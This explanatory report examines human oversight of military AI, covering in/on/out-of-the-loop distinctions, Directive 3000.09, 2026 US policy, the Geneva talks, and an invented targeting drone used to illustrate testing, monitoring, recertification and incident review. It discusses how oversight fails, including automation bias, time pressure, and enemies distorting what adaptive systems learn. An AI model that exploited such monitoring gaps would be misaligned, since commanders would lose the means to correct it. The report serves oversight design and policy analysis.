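# Human oversight of military AI: roles, training and the design of human-machine teams

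## What does it mean for a person to oversee a military AI system?

Human oversight of a military AI system is a person's ability to follow what the system does, judge it, and change or stop it in time to affect the outcome. Armed forces now use such systems to find targets, plan strikes, steer drones and shoot down missiles, and most say that people remain in charge. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as the deliberate work of monitoring a system and intervening. An organisation has to assign people to this work and train them, so someone who merely happens to sit in front of the screen does not qualify. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

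### Four kinds of system

Decision-support software finds, ranks or recommends options but does not release a weapon. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video and radar. Its image-recognition software shows users yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another function proposes a weapon for each target. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000. A colleague credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Both men were promoting the system, and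 the number of targets struck does not show how closely anyone examined each one.

Supervised air defence systems work faster than people can. The Phalanx gun, for example, has protected US Navy ships since 1980. In automatic mode, it needs no human input to search for, detect, track and fire at targets and then check the result, because a missile skimming the sea leaves two or three seconds to react (Saxton, 2026, *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*). The crew decides when to switch that mode on and off.

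An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard, but a person may still control it remotely. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes armed Ukrainian ground robots that held front-line positions for forty-five days in late 2025, with soldiers steering them from safe locations throughout.

Some weapons select their own targets. Saxton writes that British forces can fire a salvo of Brimstone missiles into a defined area, where the missiles pick targets. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers any that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises, so Phalanx falls under it too. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 wording was "human operator" and that the 2023 text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person. Usage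 is looser outside the Pentagon. According to an article in Just Security, the term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning and people routinely confuse its sub-categories.

Armed forces often call the people and machines in any of these arrangements a human-machine team. In its broad sense, the term covers people and AI systems that share a task, with a stated division of work and authority. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, think this sense is too broad. Their example is a drone operator whose software recognises targets in the video. They point out that this case fits the British defence ministry's description of human-machine teaming, but they would call the software a tool because it shares no understanding of the situation with the operator and cannot take on or hand back tasks as events change.

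### One target, from detection to damage

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck, possibly a rocket launcher, under some trees. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) sets out six steps for fleeting targets like this one: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, sensors and analysts pick up something that might be a target. Staff can pass it on for closer examination, discard it, put it on the no-strike list or keep looking. Much of what Maven does belongs to this step. A person can direct the sensors, check every detection, or look only at what the software has marked. In the last case, no one sees a launcher that the software misses.

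Analysts identify the truck during the fix step. They turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is and its exact location, and they estimate how long it will stay exposed. That estimate sets how much time everyone after them has to work. Sensors then track the truck, and if they lose it, the analysts usually have to fix it again.

The decision comes in the step the doctrine calls "target". Operations staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted sites. Others choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The commander, or someone with delegated authority, then approves or refuses the strike. The department concedes that this can take a long time because so many requirements must be satisfied.

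To engage the target, the headquarters sends an order, which those carrying it out must receive and understand. Identification continues during the attack, so a person can still call it off if a bus pulls up beside the truck, provided the weapon allows this. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second strike. Their findings come too late to change the first strike, but the people who maintain the software can use them to check whether it identified the truck correctly.

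A machine can take over one step and leave the rest to people, or it can carry out several itself. The Cipher Brief gives a Ukrainian example of each. Avengers, a program that analyses drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, while people validate the targets and allocate the munitions. Octopus, an interceptor drone, was designed to detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without human approval for each intercept.

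### Which loop, and which decision?

Military writers usually describe a person's place by reference to a loop:

- human in the loop: the system acts only after a person approves the action;
- human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it;
- human out of the loop: the system acts with no person able to step in during the action.

Avengers has a human in the loop, and Octopus has a human on the loop. Saxton's article gives drones running software from the company Occam as an example of a human out of the loop. They wait in cover inside a set area and strike whatever advances. They receive no radio signal, which protects them from jamming but presumably means nobody can recall them. The developer says people do their part beforehand, when they set how the drones should behave.

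These labels are inexact because they depend on the period considered. A sailor who can switch Phalanx off at any point in a watch is on the loop over an hour, but is out of the loop during a single engagement, because two or three seconds is too short for anyone to object.

The word "loop" is also ambiguous. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a control loop from an information loop. In a control loop, sensors send readings and the machinery receives instructions in return, so a person in the loop can change what happens. Someone whose colleagues keep them "in the loop" receives information but is not normally expected to act on it. In machine learning, the people "in the loop" label data or correct a model while it is learning, usually long before any mission. Soldiers may instead think of the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which each side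 tries to complete faster than its enemy. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, argues that direct human control of each action conflicts with this goal because it loses the speed for which the force wanted the machine.

"There is a human in the loop" means little unless the speaker specifies which loop and which decision. An officer who approves a missile strike on a truck is in the loop for the engagement. But if software found the truck, identified it and proposed the missile, the officer may have had no part in those choices and may see only their result. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking who is involved, where they sit, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. Their examples are mostly civilian, but the same questions apply to a strike. As Saxton notes, the US directive on autonomous weapons does not use the phrase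 "human in the loop" and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording already present in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

### Operating and managing

An operator who watches Phalanx and an officer who approves a strike are both operating, which means using or supervising a system while it is running on a mission. Managing is the work done before and after missions: testing, setting limits, assigning and training crews, approving updates, and reviewing incidents. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Real-time oversight means catching a single bad output before it does harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing results over days or weeks, which leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts.

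*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, leaving out performance monitoring and engineering decisions even where the overseer also does that work. The wider definition is more useful for weapons, because engineers decide well before a mission what an operator will be able to see and stop. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary targeting program that goes through the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. Separate guidance on responsible AI calls for human oversight, but the pathway's rules include no fixed check that such oversight is technically possible before the program enters its execution phase. A careful program manager could still make that check.

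The work falls to several people, and one person may hold more than one role.

| Role | During the mission | Before and after it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Approves or refuses strikes, or delegates that authority | Sets objectives, priorities and acceptable risk |
| Operator | Runs or supervises the system and stops it if necessary | Trains on it and reports faults |
| Analyst | Checks detections and identifications, judges damage | Reports errors that later evidence confirms |
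| Legal adviser | Advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement | Reviews the limits on the system's use |
| Tester | Usually absent | Measures how system and crew perform in realistic conditions |
| Maintainer | Keeps sensors, data links and software working | Installs updates and records what changed |

### What an overseer needs

Filling these posts does not guarantee that anyone in them can affect the outcome. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only with power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the job. Gaube and colleagues add that, to have this knowledge, the overseer must have the right signs available, notice them and interpret them correctly. Both lists come from analysis of what must be true before a person can avert a harm, rather than from experiments. By these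 analyses, an operator needs information, time, competence and the power to change the outcome.

A person overseeing a military AI system needs information they can use to judge its conclusions. If the system draws a yellow box around a truck, that box is a conclusion, and an officer who cannot look at the video behind it can only accept or reject it without checking it.

The volume of recommendations, as well as their speed, can leave people too little time to review them. Tom's Hardware reports that the head of the US geospatial intelligence agency claimed Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It adds that one Army corps reportedly uses about 20 people for work that once took a cell of 2,000. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. This calculation is only an illustration,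 because the figures come from separate claims.

Competence includes knowledge of the target and of how the software fails, as well as the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

As for power, they warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something. A faulty stop button is one example. If headquarters routinely ignores objections, the effect is the same even when the equipment works.

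Having more of one condition for oversight does not make up for lacking another. Even a highly trained sailor with a perfect view of the radar and a working switch cannot judge a missile in two seconds.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

Even a well-placed reviewer may make the result worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI was already outperforming the people. Because that average covers many different tasks, it can't establish whether a reviewer would make the results worse for a particular weapon. Part of the explanation for the losses is that a reviewer can make two kinds of error, accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one.

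Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system makes 1,000 strike recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A cautious reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong ones but also 95 of the 950 right ones. The reviewer makes the correct decision in 895 cases, whereas approving every recommendation without review would have been correct in 950. Review therefore reduces the number of correct decisions, even though it cuts wrongful strikes from 50 to 10.

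Whether it is worse for a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one depends on the task. In a strike on a building, accepting a wrong recommendation may kill a family, while rejecting a right one may only mean a missed opportunity. In air defence, rejecting a right recommendation can let a missile hit the ship.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling a real sign from background noise. With the same evidence and skill, a reviewer who becomes stricter catches more wrong recommendations but also rejects more right ones. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence or better judgement. Trust also affects the balance between them. Operators who trust a machine too much let its mistakes through, a tendency known as automation bias. Rickli and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which operators trust a sound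 system so little that they lose its benefit.

A military can influence how often its reviewers make either error, because it assigns their roles, trains them and decides how they share the work with the machine. The practical questions are where people should be relative to the machine for each kind of decision, how armed forces should train them, and which designs of human-machine team are safe enough to use.

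## What do law and military policy require of the people in charge?

The law of war places its duties on people, including anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties do not specify how much of the compliance checking a person must do, or how much time that person must have.

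Governments and campaigners have proposed different wording to fill this gap, but none of it sets a numerical threshold for human judgment or control. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". Drafts discussed at the UN talks in Geneva have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### The American directive

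Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 version and kept its central standard. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to the DoD ManTech website.

The standard is mainly a duty on designers, who must build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement. A weapon could meet it on paper and still go to a crew too rushed to exercise any. Other parts of the directive deal with the people who build, test and use the weapon:

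- Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.
- The military departments must certify that operators have had training that equips them to exercise judgement. They must also review this training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, including when an enemy interferes with it.
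- Designers must provide an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It has to show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Designers must also make the weapon complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it has to break off or get more input from the operator.
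- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts.

An inspector could easily check some of this, such as whether there is a procedure for switching the weapon off. But the directive sets no time within which the procedure must work, no limit on how many weapons one operator may supervise and no minimum score for operators. Its glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate". The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy in weapons, but it has no equivalent for the performance of the people supervising them.

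New autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that tests or trials have shown that the interface, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgement. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

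Several kinds of weapon do not need these approvals. One exemption covers operator-supervised defences that fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles, to protect staffed bases, crewed ships or drones. Phalanx qualifies when it defends a ship against missiles. The directive counts a weapon as operator-supervised if people can stop its engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A Phalanx crew may be able to end a run of mistaken firings in time to meet that test, even though nobody can stop the first burst. Commanders need the senior approvals before they put an exempt weapon to another use, such as firing automatically at people.

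Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too. An operator selects an individual target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon may then find, track and home in on it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. A missile like the Brimstone described above, which picks targets inside an area, could count as semi-autonomous if an American operator had singled out one tank column. If the operator had chosen only the area and the type of vehicle, the missile would probably count as autonomous and need the approvals.

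The directive covers only weapons, so decision-support software such as Maven appears to fall outside it, at least when the software is separate from any weapon. An officer who approves a target that Maven proposed still has every duty under the law of war. But the directive's requirements for interfaces and operator training apply to the weapon that carries out the strike, and the officer may have made the hard judgement much earlier, while using the software. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in American drone strikes, and that no government-wide policy covers law enforcement or border control.

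Critics had asked the Pentagon to explain the central phrase of its policy. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, noted that the 2023 revision again did not explain it. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the language recognises the value of human judgement, but called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

For AI more broadly, a 2021 Pentagon memo set out six "responsible AI" tenets, which encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's 300 or more AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously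 monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets are a memo and not a department instruction. The office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV quotes the new text at length. The doctrine's chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. Its forecast is for "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which in this report's terms would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous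 systems".

The same doctrine cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them. The revision also puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

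When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine and the reply can both be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing the present. But whether the reply is true depends on what the official counts as AI and as a critical decision. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, so the reply is true only if the official did not regard such a gun as one of the department's "AI technologies".

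On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by a review every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires the Pentagon to ensure that the AI it adopts respects the chain of command and is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to this report's definition of oversight, but it does not require the correction to come in time. The memorandum explicitly mentions human oversight only once, to criticise America's competitors for having little regard for it.

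It also gave officials 120 days to develop and implement a curriculum that teaches staff to use AI systems according to the rules and keeps them informed about what they can and cannot do. Commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties, but the text does not state how much judgement they must exercise over an attack. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order to revise the directive could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

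The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Congress requires notice to its defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the notice need not be public. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued work on new organisations to buy and use such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 30 September that set out a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported further deadlines for that work.

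Congress may turn some of the policy into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This requirement goes further than the central standard of Directive 3000.09, which is that weapon systems be designed to allow people to exercise that judgment.

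The committee would also require that human operators be able to supervise the systems, intervene or end an action, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository. These requirements look hard to reconcile with a drone that receives no radio signal after launch, though that would depend on how the final law defined supervision and intervention.

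The same Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It bans outright only the use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. These provisions will bind the Pentagon only if Congress keeps them in the final act.

### Britain's debate over who chooses targets

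The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, people can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. The ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, turn its ethical principles into duties for the organisations that develop and use the technology, and require them to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

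British defence officials have since considered lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates.

The official's remark explains why a force might feel pressure to remove people from the decision, but it gives no evidence that doing so would make attacks more accurate or less harmful to civilians. How much would change in practice is also unclear, because Britain already has the Brimstone missile. The existing rule already permits a good deal of autonomy if choosing the area and the kind of target counts as a human choice, but if a person must choose each target, the missile's area mode is hard to reconcile with the rule.

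### International commitments and the Geneva talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits so that they can make judgements that fit the context. The training should also reduce automation bias, but the declaration doesn't include a way to measure whether it has worked.

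Talks on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed on guiding principles for autonomous weapons in 2019. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that these principles require humans to take responsibility for the use of such weapons at all times. This requirement guides a court or commander in assigning responsibility after an attack, but it does not specify how closely an operator must supervise the weapon during one.

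At the convention's 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states could block the negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for doing so.

A group of governmental experts then spent several years on possible rules. Under the group's 2025 working drafts, states would ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control, including through limits on targets, duration and area, and training for users. On 4 September 2026, the group reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be legally binding.

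The next review conference ran from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. Its members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, Anews reports. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open".

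The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. It also noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. But the General Assembly cannot overrule the convention's members, and all 128 of them must consent to a decision in Geneva.

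Campaigners also want some weapons prohibited and others restricted. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any that humans cannot meaningfully control. Before the conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International argued that limits must be set before armed forces start using these weapons routinely. After the conference, Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down".

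The United States has long preferred a non-binding text. At the 2021 conference, American diplomats proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which got little support. At its close, the US delegation argued that such a text would do much to clarify what international law requires and to promote standards of responsible behaviour. In 2026, the United States again opposed binding rules.

Russia has argued in its papers for the Geneva talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how its people control such weapons. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russian objections weakened the November agreement. Diplomats said that disputes over procedure had earlier led to some formal sessions being cancelled.

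Operators therefore have no new treaty duties for now. Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for a process outside the convention, as earlier campaigns did for landmines and cluster munitions. Willing states could then adopt binding rules without Russian or American consent, but those rules would not bind either country.

### Why the wording sets no threshold

An inspector judging the targeting cell from the earlier calculation, with its 72 seconds per recommendation, could time the reviews, but the word "appropriate" sets no standard to compare the times with. "Meaningful" has the same problem. "Context-appropriate" adds that the answer depends on the circumstances, but does not specify which ones matter or by how much. A measurable rule would need something like a minimum review time, a maximum caseload, or a share of planted mistakes that the reviewer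 must catch.

Whether a policy requires human judgement or human control matters more than the adjective attached to either word. The drones with Occam software, for example, strike whatever advances into a set area. A commander might study the ground, confirm that civilians have left and allow the drones to operate for two hours. The United States interprets judgement over the use of force as including decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The commander could therefore claim to have exercised judgement. Someone who insists on control would object that a family might walk into the area after an hour, when nobody can call the drones back. The ICRC's proposal could settle the case without relying on either term, because it would prohibit the drones if they directly target people.

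American officials defend the vagueness of "appropriate" as deliberate. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that no single level of human judgement suits every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. The earlier examples support this. A rule requiring thirty seconds of human review for every target might help the people inside a building that an air force plans to bomb, but it would prevent a ship from using Phalanx against a missile two seconds away. A minimum of two seconds, set to accommodate Phalanx, would do almost nothing for the people in the building.

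This is a good argument against one number for all weapons, but a much less persuasive one against a separate number for each weapon and task. The Pentagon already reviews many autonomous weapons individually, and the officials who confirm that a design allows appropriate judgement must have some idea of what would count as failure. Directive 3000.09 does not require them to state it as a figure or publish it. As a result, the department that wants the weapon also decides how much human judgement is enough, and outsiders can do little to check that decision. An international promise of "context-appropriate" control would leave governments with much the same freedom unless they also agreed on how to test it.

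Drafters can write precise rules when they choose to. A ban on using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, or on autonomous weapons that target people, does not need an adjective to describe the quality of human involvement. The Senate committee's demand for a way to end an action is also fairly easy to check, because a weapon either has one or does not. But the demand sets no time limit, so a control that takes five seconds to work would satisfy it, even though it would be useless in an engagement that lasts two seconds.

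## What does managing such a system involve in practice?

Managing a military AI system starts when a force decides what it wants the system to do and ends when it has withdrawn the system and reviewed whatever went wrong. The work includes small tasks such as measuring how quickly a stop control works before a crew depends on it. This section uses an invented drone, with invented figures, to show who has to do what. An army wants a small drone that searches an area for truck-mounted rocket launchers and asks its operator to approve each attack.

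### Stating the task and choosing the data

The officers who want the drone first work with the engineers to write down its task. "Find rocket launchers" is too vague to build or test. They need to know what other vehicles use the same roads, how long a launcher usually stays in one place, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. They might then require that the drone and operator together find 90% of launchers by day in open country, and that the operator get at least twenty seconds of video before deciding. Without a requirement like this, the supplier in effect chooses the task, and testers have no standard for failing the drone.

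Engineers then choose images to train the software and set others aside to test it. They need to know where each image came from, when it was taken and who labelled it. If nearly every picture of a launcher comes from summer exercises in a desert, the software may miss launchers in snow. Test images from the same exercises would not reveal the problem. The engineers should keep a log of sources, labels and known gaps.

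ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that the US Air Force Materiel Command will prepare data from authoritative sources and enter every AI use case in an Air Force registry named CLARA. A registry lets managers see which systems they have, but they would still need the engineers' log to learn where each one is likely to fail.

### Testing the drone and its crew together

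Testers can begin by running the software alone on the images that the engineers set aside. The result does not predict how the team will perform, because the operator will correct some of the software's mistakes and miss others. Suppose version A wrongly marks 40 harmless vehicles, of which 36 are buses and 4 are logging trucks. Version B wrongly marks only 20, all logging trucks, which look much like launchers from above. The operator recognises every bus but only half of the logging trucks. A test of the software alone would favour version B, but the operator would miss two of version A's mistakes and ten of version B's.

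People also behave differently depending on the machine they supervise. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which sets out research needs for the US Air Force, concludes from decades of research that people often struggle to direct and oversee AI systems. Some causes are human, such as poor vigilance and misplaced trust, while others come from designs that hide what the system is doing or leave the operator with too little to do. Testers can observe these problems only when people are operating the system.

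The study calls for better ways to evaluate these teams. Its conclusions suggest measuring the operator's workload, trust, situation awareness, and the team's success in both routine and novel situations. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. In a team, it covers the surroundings, the wider system, each member's tasks, and how well each member is performing.

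For the drone, testers could pause a trial and ask the operator which area the drone has searched and what it will do if the radio link fails. They could measure trust by comparing how often the operator approves the drone's correct requests with how often the operator approves its incorrect ones, especially in conditions where the software performs poorly. They should also introduce unrehearsed events. Their report should give the team's scores, the software version and the conditions of each trial. Without joint testing, the crew may first encounter a mistaken request from the drone during combat.

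A Pentagon competition includes some testing of this kind. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes the competition, which seeks software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Companies test their entries beside operators in the field, and evaluators consider whether each entry reduces the operator's workload. Workload is a poor measure by itself, because an operator who approves every request without checking it also has little work.

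### Legal review, limits and authority

Lawyers then decide whether commanders could use the drone lawfully, and under what conditions. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review every new weapon. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. The lawyers need the joint test results because they cannot tell from the software's error rate how often the crew would attack a logging truck. They record their conclusions and conditions in a written opinion. Without one, a commander may send the drone somewhere it cannot reliably distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

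The commander sets the drone's operating limits with advice from the testers and lawyers. Without limits, a unit could use the drone where nobody has tested it. If the testers flew it only by day in open country, the limits should exclude towns and night flights. The commander might allow the drone to search an area five kilometres wide for two hours, attack only launchers, and return if it loses its link. Engineers enter these limits in the software, and staff repeat them in the mission order so that the crew can check that the two match.

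The unit commander also assigns the crew and decides who may approve or refuse an attack. The commander needs to know who has trained on the current software and how long each person has been on duty. Gaube and colleagues suggest that an expert can review borderline cases, so the drone's operator might pass an unclear image to an analyst. A roster should list each person's qualifications and powers. Without one, the operator and the analyst may each assume that the other is checking the image, or an operator who sees a bus may wait for permission to refuse the attack.

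### Briefing the crew and monitoring the mission

Before take-off, the mission leader briefs the crew on the limits, the position of friendly troops, recent civilian movements and any change to the software. The crew also need to know where the software is weak and what to do if the link fails. A crew that misses the briefing may discover a new fault only while deciding whether to attack. The National Academies consider briefings and debriefings promising times to show operators how an AI system works, because people are less busy then and the mission supplies relevant examples. The leader keeps the briefing notes and a list of who attended.

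During the flight, the operator judges each request while a supervisor watches the overall pattern of requests. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observing a system against benchmarks, such as performance thresholds the organisation set in advance. If the drone made three requests an hour in trials and now makes thirty, the supervisor should suspect a fault, an enemy trick or a change in traffic. The supervisor therefore needs the trial figures and the power to pause the mission.

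The drone and its control station should log the video, every request, the operator's answer and the time of each. Without this log, investigators cannot tell whether the operator had two seconds or twenty to decide. Someone should also monitor the requests for patterns, because otherwise the operator may treat thirty bad requests as thirty separate problems.

### Updates and recertification

When a testing authority certifies the drone, it confirms that one version met certain requirements in certain conditions. That evidence loses value when engineers retrain the software, because training that corrects one mistake can introduce another. It can also lose value while the software stays the same. For example, if the enemy starts hiding launchers under a new kind of netting, the drone may miss launchers it would have found in the trials.

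Software that keeps learning in service is harder to certify. As Ayeza Areej explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, most AI systems learn from fixed data before deployment, and developers can test them against known scenarios. A system that continues to learn may change in combat, after testing has ended. An enemy can also use camouflage, deception or electronic warfare to distort what the system learns. Two drones that start with identical software could behave differently after a month with different units, and both might differ from the certified version.

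An update can also make the operators' experience misleading. Versions A and B in the earlier example could be the same drone before and after retraining. Crews who flew version A learned to look for buses. Version B no longer marks buses, and all its mistakes involve logging trucks, which the crews have rarely had to judge. Retraining has halved the software's mistakes, but the number that operators fail to catch has risen fivefold.

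The person who approves an update therefore needs a list of what the engineers changed, results from repeating the old tests, and a new trial with crews. The trial should focus on the kinds of mistake that have become more common. Lawyers need to check that their opinion still applies, and operators need practice with the new version before a mission. The approval record should name the version, the tests, the approver and the crews who have qualified on it. If the army skips recertification, it may deploy a drone that differs from the one its testers, lawyers and operators know.

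Directive 3000.09 already requires further testing after changes to an autonomous weapon, to check that its safety features still work. But repeating every test for every update could leave crews flying for months with software that the enemy has learned to fool. A correction to the map's colours could reasonably get a shorter trial than a newly trained target recogniser.

For weapons that adapt in service, Areej recommends limits on where and when they operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to deactivate or reassess them. An army could avoid much of the difficulty by letting its drones collect data in the field but not learn from it there. Engineers would then retrain the software on the ground and freeze the new version for testing.

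### Withdrawal and incident review

Somebody must be able to ground the drone. A unit commander can do this for one unit, but a fault in the shared software requires a program manager who can ground the whole fleet. That manager needs reports from every unit and a threshold set in advance, such as twice the rate of wrong requests seen in trials. The withdrawal order should identify the version, the reason and the tests the drone must pass before it returns. Without a threshold and a person responsible for applying it, units that have come to depend on the drone are likely to keep flying it.

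After a wrongful strike or a near miss, investigators from outside the unit reconstruct the events. They need the mission log, the limits, the roster, the training records and the approval for the software version. They may find that the operator approved a bad request because the briefing left out a known fault, or that the training data contained no logging trucks. Their report should go to the engineers and testers as well as to the commander, because if the army blames the operator and closes the case, every other drone will still have the same fault.

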